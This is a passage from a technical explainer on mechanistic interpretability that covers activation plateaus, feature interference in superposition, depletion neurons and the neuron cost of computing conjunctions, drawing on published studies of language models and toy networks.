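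Experiments on groups of neurons show larger and more specific effects. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing a group tied to one language or culture in Qwen2.5-7B mainly harmed predictions on text from that language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron in layer 31 that perfectly separates Arabic from other languages, but no single neuron that controls the output language. If many neurons with different thresholds contribute to the same feature, some with positive and some with negative output weights, their sum could level off even though no single neuron does.

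### Plateaus in the output

A more direct test is to increase the evidence gradually and measure the response. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this for whole models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For each pair, they took the residual vectors at the last token after the first layer, A from the first prompt and B from the second. They then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's residual vector moved from its original value.

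In a linear model, the distance would grow in proportion to α. In Qwen2-0.5B, for pairs like this one, it hardly grew when there was only a little of B, as with a threshold, then jumped, then levelled off once there was enough of B, as with a cap. For endings that were close in meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" or of "dust", the curve was nearly straight. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the areas of activation space that produce them "stable regions".

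They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, with OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened over training. Models with random weights gave almost straight curves, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for several other model families, "with a notable exception of Gemma". But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations instead of straight lines.

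No single neuron produces the jump. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer had gates with a different sign at the two ends of the path, while the output crossed only one boundary. Many mild steps in a row can also produce one sharp jump. For example, if each layer applies f(α) = 2 · [ReLU(α − 0.25) − ReLU(α − 0.75)], a value that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0, while one that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1. The slope in the middle doubles with each layer and reaches 8 after three. Consistent with this, the jump was smoother when Janiak and colleagues replaced the vector after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, which left fewer layers to act on it.

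### Which component makes the plateaus?

Attention heads, like MLPs, could also ignore weak evidence and cap strong evidence. A head's softmax turns scores into weights that sum to 1, so a token's weight stays near 0 while its score is well below the others, rises as its score passes them, and levels off near 1.

Normalisation also bends the curve. If A and B are at right angles and equally long, the point halfway between them is only 0.71 times as long. Rescaling to full length makes the direction change faster near the middle, at a rate of 1/(α² + (1 − α)²), which is 1 at either end and 2 halfway. This bend is much milder than the measured one. It disappears if the path is a rotation that keeps the length constant, but plateaus still appear along such rotations.

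Experiments on GPT-2 Large suggest that the MLPs cause the plateaus. Holding the output of every attention layer at its average over the path barely changes the curves, whereas holding the MLP outputs at their averages removes the plateaus. A version of the model without normalisation layers has nearly the same plateaus as the original. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2 and was trained further after the layers were removed, so its MLPs may now produce an effect that normalisation used to help produce.

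The MLPs in GPT-2 Large are also most sensitive to their input at the jump, and more of their neurons change sign there per unit of distance than on either side. This is roughly what we would expect if many neurons had thresholds clustered at the boundary, but the result doesn't identify pairs of neurons that cancel each other as in the two-neuron step.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also conclude that MLPs are mainly responsible for the flat regions. In many of their tests on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they removed all the context except a start marker, so attention had very little context to use, and the flat regions remained. They rotated a residual vector in a full circle and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly near vectors from real text and quickly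 between them. Pairs of artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually had no stretch of fast change between them, so the flat regions seem to reflect distinctions the model has learned.

Language is one of these distinctions. In layers 16 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Finlayson and colleagues found separate flat regions for English, Chinese and Greek. The English region was the largest. As they rotated a vector from English towards Chinese, the model's top prediction switched from English to Chinese tokens at about the point where the vector crossed between regions. This is closer to the "is this Python code?" example than any of the context-neuron experiments, because it shows how the response changes as evidence for a language increases.

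Adding a fixed "English to Chinese" vector to the residual stream, at a tuned strength, produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time on English web text. Choosing the strength separately for each token, to reach the flattest point of the Chinese region, raised this to 77.9%. On Wikipedia text, the gain was only one percentage point.

It is less clear whether each feature has its own threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated vectors in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards concept directions, including those for ten natural and nine programming languages, and measured how far each vector had to rotate to leave the plateau. If only the overall size of the push mattered, an even mixture of two directions would need the same push as either alone, after allowing for differences in sensitivity. If each direction had a fully separate threshold, the mixture would need √2 times as much, or 41% more.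 They fitted an exponent p, where the mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push of a single direction, and found an average p of 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. By this formula, the mixture needs about 6% more push for concept directions and 0.5% more for random ones.

That is a small effect, although the exponents were also above 2 in five other models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true effect is larger, because their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They also acknowledge that plateaus might come from a general robustness to disturbance, unrelated to correcting errors in particular features.

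### An attention head that applies a threshold

Although attention does little for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, it can do the same job elsewhere. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which makes individual computations easier to trace. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or, if the list was nested, with two. It did so in three steps:

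1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes a "bracket" signal into the residual stream.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives every earlier token about the same weight, so it outputs the average of this signal over the context. The model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax that absorbs attention when no token has a high score. Only in nested lists does the depth signal beat the sink, and the head then promotes the double bracket.

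With one token of score z and a sink of score s, the token's weight is e^z/(e^z + e^s), where e is now the constant 2.718. For s = 10, the weight is 0.007 at z = 5, 0.993 at z = 15 and above 0.9999 at z = 25. The softmax therefore provides both a threshold and a cap, while an MLP would need two ReLU neurons to do the same.

The circuit can misjudge nesting depth because it applies its threshold to an average over tokens. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length has an average of 0.1. But a nested list of 40 tokens has an average of only 0.05, lower than the short flat list, so no fixed threshold can classify all three correctly. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed that the full model closes long nested lists with a single bracket. They also made the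 model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

This three-step account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that are also part of the circuit, so MLPs may contribute to the decision as well. Ordinary dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists, which suggests that they too rely on an average. But a fixed threshold on a diluted average would fail whether attention or an MLP applied it, so we can't tell from these failures which one does.

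## How does the non-linearity limit interference between features?

Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.3. A neuron whose input weights are the B direction then receives 1 from B and 0.3 from A. With a ReLU and a bias of −0.4, it outputs 0 when only A is present, 0.6 when only B is, and 0.9 when both are.

| Features present | Weighted sum z | ReLU(z − 0.4) | Divided by 0.6 | With a cap |
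|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The bias removes A's false signal, but it also subtracts 0.4 from B's true signal. The output weights can correct for this by dividing by 0.6, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases. In the fourth, when both features are present, the error grows from 0.3 to 0.5.

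Gurnee and colleagues call it alternating interference when A alone looks like a weak B, and simultaneous interference when A and B together look like an unusually strong B. A threshold removes alternating interference here because A alone always gives a smaller sum than B alone. It can't remove simultaneous interference, because the sums for B alone (1) and for A and B together (1.3) are both above the threshold, and ReLU preserves the difference between them. Removing it requires a cap on the output, such as the two-neuron step 2 · [ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(z − 0.9)] in the last column.

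If A and B were the only features, the neuron could avoid interference through its input weights alone. Input weights of B − 0.3A are at right angles to A, so they give 0.91 when B is present and 0 when it isn't, whether or not A is present. But when there are more features than dimensions, turning the weights away from one feature turns them towards others, and some interference always remains.

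### Why rare and mutually exclusive features suit a threshold

If A and B are independent and each is present on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is present on about 2% of tokens and both are present on 0.01%. Nanda uses these figures in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to argue that two sparse features can share a direction with little simultaneous interference. If each were present on 30% of tokens, both would be present on 9%. The benefit of representing a feature grows with its frequency p, while the frequency of simultaneous interference grows with p², so halving p halves the benefit but cuts the interference to a quarter.

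Mutually exclusive features can't interfere with each other simultaneously. A token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so a neuron that responds to both phrases only responds to one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Later layers could use a separate signal for the type of text to determine which feature a neuron had detected.

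A threshold works less well for features that vary in strength. B at strength 0.3 gives the same sum as A at strength 1, so no bias can keep one and discard the other. At strength 0.5, B produces an output of 0.1, which is a sixth of its output at full strength instead of half. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a non-linear readout suppresses rare, small interference but also shrinks the true values.

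The non-linearity may also fail to remove interference when each feature is rare but there are very many of them. Suppose a model has 10,000 features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and each is present at strength 1 on 1% of tokens, so about 100 are present at once. Two of these directions typically overlap by only 0.016, but 100 such overlaps with random signs add up to an error of about 0.16. With a bias of −0.4, a neuron for an absent feature would still activate about 0.5% of the time, producing about 50 false positives per token alongside the 100 features that are present. A bias of −0.6 would cut the false positives to fewer than one per token, but about 0.5% of the features that are present would go undetected.

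### The negative-bias filter in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector x holds the strengths of the features. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back. In each training example, a feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The best network without the ReLU represents only as many features as it has dimensions, but adding the ReLU lets it represent more when features are sparse.

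Splitting the loss by the number of features present shows why. With n features, each particular set of k features occurs with probability (1 − S)^k · S^(n−k), so when S is close to 1, nearly all examples have one feature or none. If one feature is present, the outputs for all the others should be zero. A negative signal at those outputs adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU turns it into zero.

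The arrangement with the least harmful interference is therefore an antipodal pair, with A along one direction and B along the opposite one. If h is the position on that line, ReLU(h) recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel and both outputs are zero. Shi and colleagues report that this ReLU readout recovers almost all of both features' variance as they become sparser, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

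Antipodal pairs need no bias, but tighter packings do. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the trained network arranges them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so directions of length 1 would overlap by 0.31, almost the same as the overlap between A and B above. The negative bias pushes this small positive signal below zero, and longer directions restore the true signal. If every feature has strength 1 when present, recovery is exact with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45.

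| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network misses both and gives a positive output for feature 2, which is absent. So interference between features that are present together can change which features the network detects, as well as exaggerate a feature's strength.

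Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks mostly avoid such cases. Features that occur together end up at right angles when there is room, and features that never occur together tend to share directions, preferably opposite ones.

They also found a filter that uses a second neuron instead of a bias, in a network trained to output the absolute value of each feature. One neuron has input weights of 2 for A and −½ for B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. When B is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. Another neuron responds to A and subtracts enough from B's output to make it negative, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. If both features are present, this can also erase B's correct output.

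These networks apply a ReLU to their output, but a transformer's MLP layer doesn't. It adds its output to the residual stream unfiltered, so each neuron that later reads the stream has to apply its own threshold.

### When overlap helps

When there isn't room to keep correlated features apart, the toy networks place them close together, so each adds to the other's signal. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this case using word statistics from real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the same kind of network to compress and recover a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage.

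When the input contained only "Beatles", the network barely recovered the word. In real passages, its reconstruction explained more than half the variance in whether "Beatles" was present. For 81% of the passages containing the word, signals from the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar passages didn't contain "Beatles", the ReLU and negative bias suppressed the false positive. The threshold thus separates strong combined evidence from weak evidence, as it does for "is Python code", and some of that evidence comes from the overlap between features.

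This arrangement also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference, each feature's direction must have length about 1, so the total squared weight is roughly the number of features. If the data vary mainly along a few shared patterns, a linear solution needs a total squared weight of only about the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found more of this arrangement in networks with few dimensions and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

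Most words still depended on the non-linearity. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the required accuracy, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear readout.

### Do large weights and negative biases reveal superposition?

Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the pentagon to look for superposition in Pythia. They placed n mutually exclusive features evenly around a circle and solved for the squared length and bias that recover each one exactly.

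| Features in two dimensions | Overlap between neighbours, at length 1 | Squared length | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 5.24 | −4.24 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20.43 | −19.43 |

Any number of features fits in two dimensions in theory, but in practice the outputs become very sensitive to small errors. With 20 features, an input that is 5% too strong gives 2.02 for the correct feature and 0.97 for each of its two neighbours.

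The calculation suggests that neurons reading heavily overlapping features should have large input weights and large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias, for every neuron in seven Pythia models. The product was markedly more negative in the early layers, as predicted, and they concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

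They acknowledge that other factors could explain the pattern. Their construction has one neuron for every feature, so it covers features that overlap in the residual stream but not neurons shared between features. They consider it plausible that the two occur together.

The measure also depends on how a neuron's weights are scaled. Tripling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias, and dividing its output weights by three, leaves the layer's output unchanged but makes the product nine times as large. The same is nearly true of GELU neurons when pre-activations are large. Comparing the bias with the weighted sum that a real feature produces would be more informative, because such rescaling doesn't affect that comparison.

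Sharp AND gates would produce the same pattern without any superposition. The GELU gate with a pre-activation of 4(x + y − 1.5) has an input weight vector of length 5.7 and a bias of −6, even if the directions for "Eiffel" and "Tower" are at right angles and the neuron detects nothing else. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, so we expect many such gates there.

A small bias in later layers doesn't imply a low threshold, because the threshold can come from the nearly constant component of the residual stream that Tuomi found in Phi-2 and Pythia-1.4B. The difference between early and later layers could therefore partly reflect whether the threshold comes from the bias or from this component. The weight statistics are compatible with superposition in early layers, but the neurons there that respond to many unrelated compound words are better evidence for it.

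### Writing a feature no earlier than necessary

A feature stays in the residual stream until something removes it, so it can interfere with every later layer. Gurnee and colleagues conjecture that if only middle layers use the feature "is in Paris", the model is better off not writing it earlier. In Pythia 6.9B, writing it 11 layers earlier than needed would expose about 180,000 additional neurons to it.

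Those neurons' thresholds would absorb some of the interference, but every unnecessary feature in the stream leaves less margin for the others. For example, the B neuron above outputs zero when A appears alone, but A uses up 0.3 of the neuron's 0.4 margin. If a feature C with an overlap of 0.2 appears as well, the neuron outputs 0.1 although B is absent.

A threshold can stop a unit from writing part of a feature before all the evidence for it is present, though delaying a feature doesn't require a non-linearity. If a linear unit reads the residual stream at " Tower" before attention has copied "Eiffel" there, it writes half of the "in Paris" feature, whereas the AND gate writes nothing.

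Evidence can also build up over several layers. Suppose the evidence for Python code is 0.3 at layer 2, 0.7 at layer 5 and 1.6 at layer 8, and a unit in each layer reads it and writes "is Python code". Linear units would add 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6, so the feature would already have a total strength of 1 after layer 5. The two-neuron step with its threshold at 1 would add 0, 0 and 1.

Neither example shows that trained models time their features this way, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. One direct test would be to add the "in Paris" direction several layers before the model normally writes it and measure how much this harms predictions unrelated to Paris. The baseline would be the harm from adding random directions of the same length at the layer where the model normally writes the feature. If adding the "in Paris" direction early did no more harm than that, there would be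 little reason to delay it.

### Clearing features from the residual stream

A model could also limit interference by removing a feature after its last use. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the dimensions of the residual stream to memory and speculated that some components free up space for later layers. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies this "memory management" in a small model called GELU-4L. The accompanying post of the same name describes a sequence of four steps:

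1. The embedding, an attention head or an MLP layer writes a direction to the stream.
2. Later components use it.
3. Another component writes the negative of that direction, which clears it.
4. The later part of the model reuses the direction.

Clearing can mislead researchers who use direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component's output directly changes the scores for the next token. If an early head adds 2 units along some direction and a later layer subtracts them, the method attributes to the head an effect that never reaches the final output.

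Erasing a direction doesn't require a non-linearity. If the stream has a component of size c along a direction u, a linear unit that reads u and writes −u subtracts c and leaves zero. With a ReLU and a bias of −1, the result is instead

c − ReLU(c − 1)

which equals c up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. So one neuron that partly removes its own input can cap a feature, because the residual stream already carries the uncapped copy. If the stream carries B at a strength of 1.3 because of simultaneous interference, this neuron reduces it to 1. Normalisation complicates this slightly, since it rescales c before the neuron reads it.

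A neuron that instead adds to its own input can widen the gap between strong and weak signals. For example, c + ReLU(c − 0.5) leaves an input of 0.3 unchanged but raises an input of 1 to 1.5.

To see how common such neurons are, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared input and output weights in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each neuron in these models' gated MLPs has a gate and a linear input. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine similarity between its linear input weights and its output weights is above 0.5, and a depletion neuron if it is below −0.5. They call either type "conditional" if the gate's weights are roughly at right angles to the output weights, because an unrelated direction then controls whether the neuron adds or removes anything.

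A conditional depletion neuron can remove a feature selectively. If its linear input reads u and its output writes −u, it changes c to c · (1 − g), where g is the gate's output after the SiLU. The feature is unchanged at g = 0, halved at g = 0.5 and removed at g = 1. Unlike the ReLU version, this also works when c is negative.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write to a direction similar to one they read, and up to 50% do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. These percentages are higher than chance would produce, because random directions in a space this large barely overlap. In all 12 models, the median cosine between linear input and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end, where depletion becomes more common. Some models, such as OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle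 or later layers.

One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B affects the prediction of "again". It often activates strongly on punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and there it suppresses "again". It also activates in contexts with no obvious connection to "again", where the residual stream points in the "minus again" direction. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that unrelated features cause this through superposition, and that the neuron corrects the interference by adding some "again" back. This is their interpretation of a single neuron.

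When "again" is a plausible next word and already weakly present, the same neuron strengthens it. The gate's pre-activation is then slightly negative, so the SiLU output is also negative, which reverses the sign of what the neuron writes. With a ReLU gate, the neuron would write nothing here. This is an example of the near-zero behaviour that Gurnee and colleagues suspected their ReLU simplification left out.

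Gated neurons can also suppress interference without a bias. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and the linear input often detect the same concept along orthogonal directions, which they call "double checking". If an interfering feature affects only one of the two, the other stays near zero, and so does their product.

The weights alone don't show whether depletion neurons free up space for later features. A cosine of −0.5 means only a quarter of the output's squared length lies along the input direction, so a neuron just past the cut-off mostly writes something else. Gerstner and Schütze leave ablation experiments to future work. They suspect that depletion neurons in the last few layers remove features that aren't needed to predict the next token. This seems more likely than freeing up space, since very few layers remain to use it.

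The conditional depletion neurons in middle layers are better placed to free up space, as are depletion neurons in some older models without gates. Earlier studies that Gerstner and Schütze cite found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, and neurons in early layers of OPT that detect a particular token and then suppress it. This is consistent with the model clearing a token's identity after using it, but suppressing a token may simply stop the model from repeating it.

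## How many conjunctions can one layer compute with shared neurons?

The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) computes the AND of one pair of features, and m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If a later layer might use the AND of any pair, 100 features require 4,950 of these neurons. With one neuron per pair, the 16,384 neurons in a layer of Pythia 6.9B could cover all the pairs of only 181 features.

Most of those neurons would be inactive at any moment. When three of the 100 features are present, only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true. Hänni and colleagues therefore ask how few neurons a layer needs if pairs share them. In their task, universal AND, the input has m features, each 0 or 1, and at most s of them are present at once. After one ReLU layer, a fixed linear readout for each pair must return the AND of that pair to within ε. The readouts stand in for anything later layers might use, and they don't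 count as neurons.

### Random connections and averaging

Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's activation is the number of its connected features that are present, minus 1, or 0 if none are present. The readout for a pair of features averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose ten neurons are connected to both "Eiffel" and "Tower", and one of the ten also reads "French text".

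| Features present | Each of nine neurons | Tenth neuron | Average | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tower" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tower", "French text" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Eiffel", "Tower" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

When "Tower" appears in a French text without "Eiffel", the tenth neuron outputs 1 instead of 0, but the average over the ten neurons is wrong by only 0.1. The readout is never too low, so a later neuron with a suitable threshold can remove small errors like this.

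In a layer of 1,000 neurons where each connection has a 10% chance of existing, a typical pair of features would share about ten neurons. If "Tower" and two unrelated features are present, each unrelated feature connects to about one of the ten shared neurons, so the average error is 0.2. Because the connections are random, the error is 0.5 or more in about 4% of such cases. About 13 of the 4,950 pairs would share two neurons or fewer, leaving almost no neurons to average over.

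Hänni and colleagues average over more neurons to guarantee a small error for every pair and every input. They connect each feature to each of the n neurons with probability (log² m)/√n. A pair then shares about log⁴ m neurons, and an unrelated feature connects to only a fraction (log² m)/√n of them, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. A width of about log⁸ m/ε² is enough for this guarantee. That width is polylogarithmic in m (it grows like a power of log m), whereas the number of pairs grows like m².

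The saving may appear only with an enormous number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. For ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² gives 2.5 trillion neurons, while one neuron per pair would take only 0.5 trillion. The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee a saving for a million features, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, and the 1,000-neuron example suggests that approximate answers need far fewer neurons.

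These widths also assume that each feature has its own input coordinate. When features overlap, as in a residual stream, each of a neuron's many connections adds some interference. For this case, Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where √m is 1,000 for a million features. The paper's abstract gives a larger width, m^(2/3).

The same design extends to larger conjunctions with a more negative bias and denser connections. The denser connections ensure that every set of three features, for example, still shares enough neurons. If a single layer computes a whole Boolean circuit this way, its width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

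### Error correction between layers

Deep circuits need several layers in sequence, and errors can grow at every step, as they do with single AND gates. To counter this, Hänni and colleagues insert extra MLP layers that take in a noisy encoding of the features and return the same features with less interference.

Cleaning each feature separately with the two-neuron step would take two neurons per feature, more than the layer has. The shared version, as Shi and colleagues describe it, spreads each feature over a random set of neurons using a random code with entries of −1, 0 and 1. Few features are present at once, so most neurons should hold exactly −1, 0 or 1, and a rounding function built from ReLUs removes any small deviation. Some errors remain where two present features use the same neuron. If a feature uses 100 neurons and shares two of them with another present feature, its average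 over the 100 is off by at most about 0.02, regardless of the small deviations before rounding.

By alternating AND layers with correction layers, a network can imitate a circuit with m gates per layer, s of them active at a time, using about m^(2/3) · s² neurons per layer and twice the circuit's depth. This works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. But the s² factor can cancel the benefit of sharing neurons. With a million gates per layer and ten active at a time, the formula gives a million neurons per layer, as many as there are gates. Shi and colleagues also note that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

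A network that corrects errors this way should respond little to small disturbances in most directions, but more to disturbances along its features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed their plateau experiments, which measure the exponent p, to test this prediction. If p is exactly 2, the response is a quadratic form, which can single out no more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Superposition needs more directions than that, so it requires p above 2. They found values above 2 for their concept directions, for directions from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many rarely active parts), and for directions chosen because the model responds strongly to them. Principal components, which capture the most variance, gave about 2. These results are consistent with feature-specific correction, but they don't show that the model computes ANDs between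 the corrections.

### Lower bounds for chosen ANDs

Whether any other design could do better depends on what the layer has to compute. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider an ordered list of q ANDs, such as "Eiffel AND Tower" for the first output and "Michael AND Jordan" for the second. They require one architecture to compute every possible list, given the right parameters for each.

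Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes from counting. Four features form six pairs, so there are 6 · 5 · 4 = 120 ordered lists of three different pairs, and computing the ANDs in each list is a different function. Six bits of parameters have only 64 possible settings, so at least seven bits are necessary. q ANDs can be ordered in q! ways, so distinguishing the orders alone requires about q log q bits. They prove that the bound still grows at this rate if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the relevant inputs.

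A network with a constant number of layers, n × n weights per layer and a constant number of bits per weight can hold about n² bits. It therefore needs at least about √(q log q) neurons per layer to compute q features. Storing which of q features are present takes only about log q dimensions when few are present at once, so computing new features takes exponentially more neurons than representing them.

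Suppose each of the 134 million weights in one MLP layer of Pythia 6.9B held one useful bit. The layer could then compute at most about six million arbitrarily chosen ANDs, or nearly 400 per neuron. More bits per weight would raise this limit.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly meets their bound, with about √q · log q neurons. For features used in only a few ANDs, it assigns a random set of neurons to each output and connects both inputs to that set. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a set of neurons to each input and reuse it for every pair that includes that input. Adler and Shavit's construction handles features separately if they appear in more than q^(1/4) of the ANDs, which is ten when q is 10,000. It is exact when at most two features are present. Allowing v features multiplies the width by about v · 2^v · log m, and for v = 10, v · 2^v alone exceeds 10,000.

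The lower bound is compatible with the universal AND result, although the two give very different neuron counts. All pairs of 10,000 features make about 50 million ANDs, for which the lower bound's √(q log q) is about 36,000, while Hänni and colleagues' √m is 100. (Both figures leave out constants, and the second also leaves out logarithmic factors.) The results are compatible because all pairs in a fixed order make up just one function, so the parameters don't have to specify which list to compute. The selection happens in the readouts, whose weights Hänni and colleagues don't count. Shi and colleagues add that the gap doesn't come from allowing approximate answers, since a cut-off at 0.5 turns any readout with an error below 0.5 into an exact one.

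A language model's task seems closer to Adler and Shavit's. It has to compute particular conjunctions, write each one along a particular direction, and store those choices in its weights.

The residual stream also limits how many ANDs a layer can compute, even with a separate neuron for each one. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store features along random directions and calculate how many dimensions it takes to get all pairwise ANDs right at once. With 100 of a million features present, their formula gives a transition from failure to success at about 20,000 dimensions if each AND unit has its threshold at 1.5, midway between one feature and two. Raising the threshold to about 1.6 reduces this to about 14,000, because there are far more chances for a false positive than for a miss. For comparison, the residual stream of Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 dimensions. Reading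 each feature separately takes only about 5,000, so it would take fewer dimensions to clean up the individual features first and combine them afterwards. These figures apply to a random set of present features. To work for every possible set, the width would have to grow with the square of the number of features present.

### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on universal AND with 100 features, three of them present at a time. The network had a separate input coordinate for each feature and 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. Almost all pairs have neither feature present, so Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with zero, one and two present features count equally.

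The network learned to connect every neuron to every feature, unlike the theoretical design, whose connections are sparse and random. The weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in an apparently random pattern. Representative values are 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four classes, depending on which value each of the two weights takes.

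| Class | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% |

With a bias of 0.05, and if we ignore all other features, each class has the activations below. The readout multiplies each activation by 4 or −4 and adds the results.

| Class | Neither present | Feature 1 only | Feature 2 only | Both present | Multiplier in readout |
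|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The bottom row is the AND, although no single class computes it. Class A responds most strongly to the two features together, but its non-linear excess is 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0, so in this table it acts as a linear unit. The excess is −0.1 for each of B1 and B2 and 0.05 for C, and the readout's signs and factor of 4 combine these into 1. All of the non-linearity therefore comes from neurons that at least one of the features suppresses. Someone looking for the AND among the neurons most active on both features would find class A instead.

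A third feature shifts each pre-activation by 0.1 or −0.25, as much as either feature of the pair does. The learned circuit's readout can average this noise over all 1,000 neurons, while the sparse design averages only over the few neurons connected to both features. Newgas estimates that the readout's variance is proportional to s²/n in the learned circuit and to s/(√n · log² m) in the sparse one, so the learned circuit is better when few features are present at once. Newgas acknowledges that this argument relies on unproven approximations. Weight decay during training also favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

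The network kept this design even when it had as many neurons as pairs, enough to compute each AND in its own neuron without error. But when about ten or more features were present at once, some networks just returned 0.4 times the sum of the two features, a linear approximation of their AND. This was especially common in networks with no more neurons than features.

The task also affects what training finds. Shi and colleagues describe small networks trained on chosen pairs instead of all pairs. The signs of the learned weights showed that each output had a dedicated set of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's construction.

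### Can 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

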